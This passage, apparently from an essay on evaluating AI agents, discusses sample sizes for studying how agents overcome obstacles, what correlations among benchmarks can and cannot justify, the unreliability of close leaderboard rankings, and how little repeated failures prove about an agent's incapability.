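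The study would need about 150 obstacles per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model that overcomes 60% of obstacles and one that overcomes 75%. If changed requirements were the only obstacles and interrupted one turn in 220 to 400, an estimate based on Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the study would need roughly 33,000 to 60,000 turns per model. Counting broken tools and missing files as well would reduce that number. Researchers could also plant obstacles in copies of real projects, which would take far fewer resources but be less realistic.

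Such a study could show which of two models copes better, but validating a test would require enough independent models to estimate a correlation. An easier first step would be to train one model in several ways, as Singh and colleagues did, and check whether the version with the highest adaptability score also overcomes the most obstacles in real projects.

### Decisions that agreement can and cannot support

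Agreement among tests is most useful for decisions about the tests themselves. If two adaptability tests correlate at 0.99 across many independent models and with more than one harness, a developer can usually drop one, because their correlations with any outcome can differ by at most 0.14. The developer should keep both if it needs to compare particular models, because a high overall correlation can hide exceptions, such as DeepSeek-v3.1 on Gaia2.

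Agreement among tests can also help identify a mislabeled test. BBQ, for example, is labeled a bias benchmark but ranks models more like a reasoning test. Identifying the mismatch requires no outcome data, because the claim is only about what the test resembles. Disagreement between two reliable tests of supposedly the same ability is also a useful warning, because they can't both be measuring that ability correctly.

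Choosing a model by its test rankings is riskier. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found across eight benchmarks that a subset of tasks preserved agents' rankings better than their absolute scores. It concludes that ranking agents is easier to defend than estimating what they can do. But small differences in rank often mean nothing. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong et al. (2026) found that the top ten agents on each of three leaderboards formed at most two statistically distinct groups. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, stricter grading reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores differed. If several adaptability tests place a model in the top group, a company has reason to try it on its own work, but not to assume it will beat the others in that group.

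Agreement among tests cannot show that an agent is unable to overcome obstacles in the world, because all the tests might produce low scores for the same avoidable reason. On ToolMaze's permanent errors with no workaround, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better once the prompt explained when to stop. Several tests that left out this advice could all have given the model low scores that made it look incapable. High scores, including the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, likewise do not show that an agent will cope with other kinds of obstacles.

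Repeated failure is also limited evidence that an agent cannot do a task. An agent that fails all five attempts could still have a success rate of up to 45%, because an agent with that rate would fail five independent attempts about 5% of the time. After 30 independent failures, the upper limit falls to about 10%, but only for that task with that harness and prompt. Failures on several similar tests should not be counted as independent, since one missing tool or unclear instruction could cause them all. The evidence can support a narrower conclusion, such as "this agent failed to restore write access in 30 attempts with this harness", which is specific enough for a company to check on its own systems.
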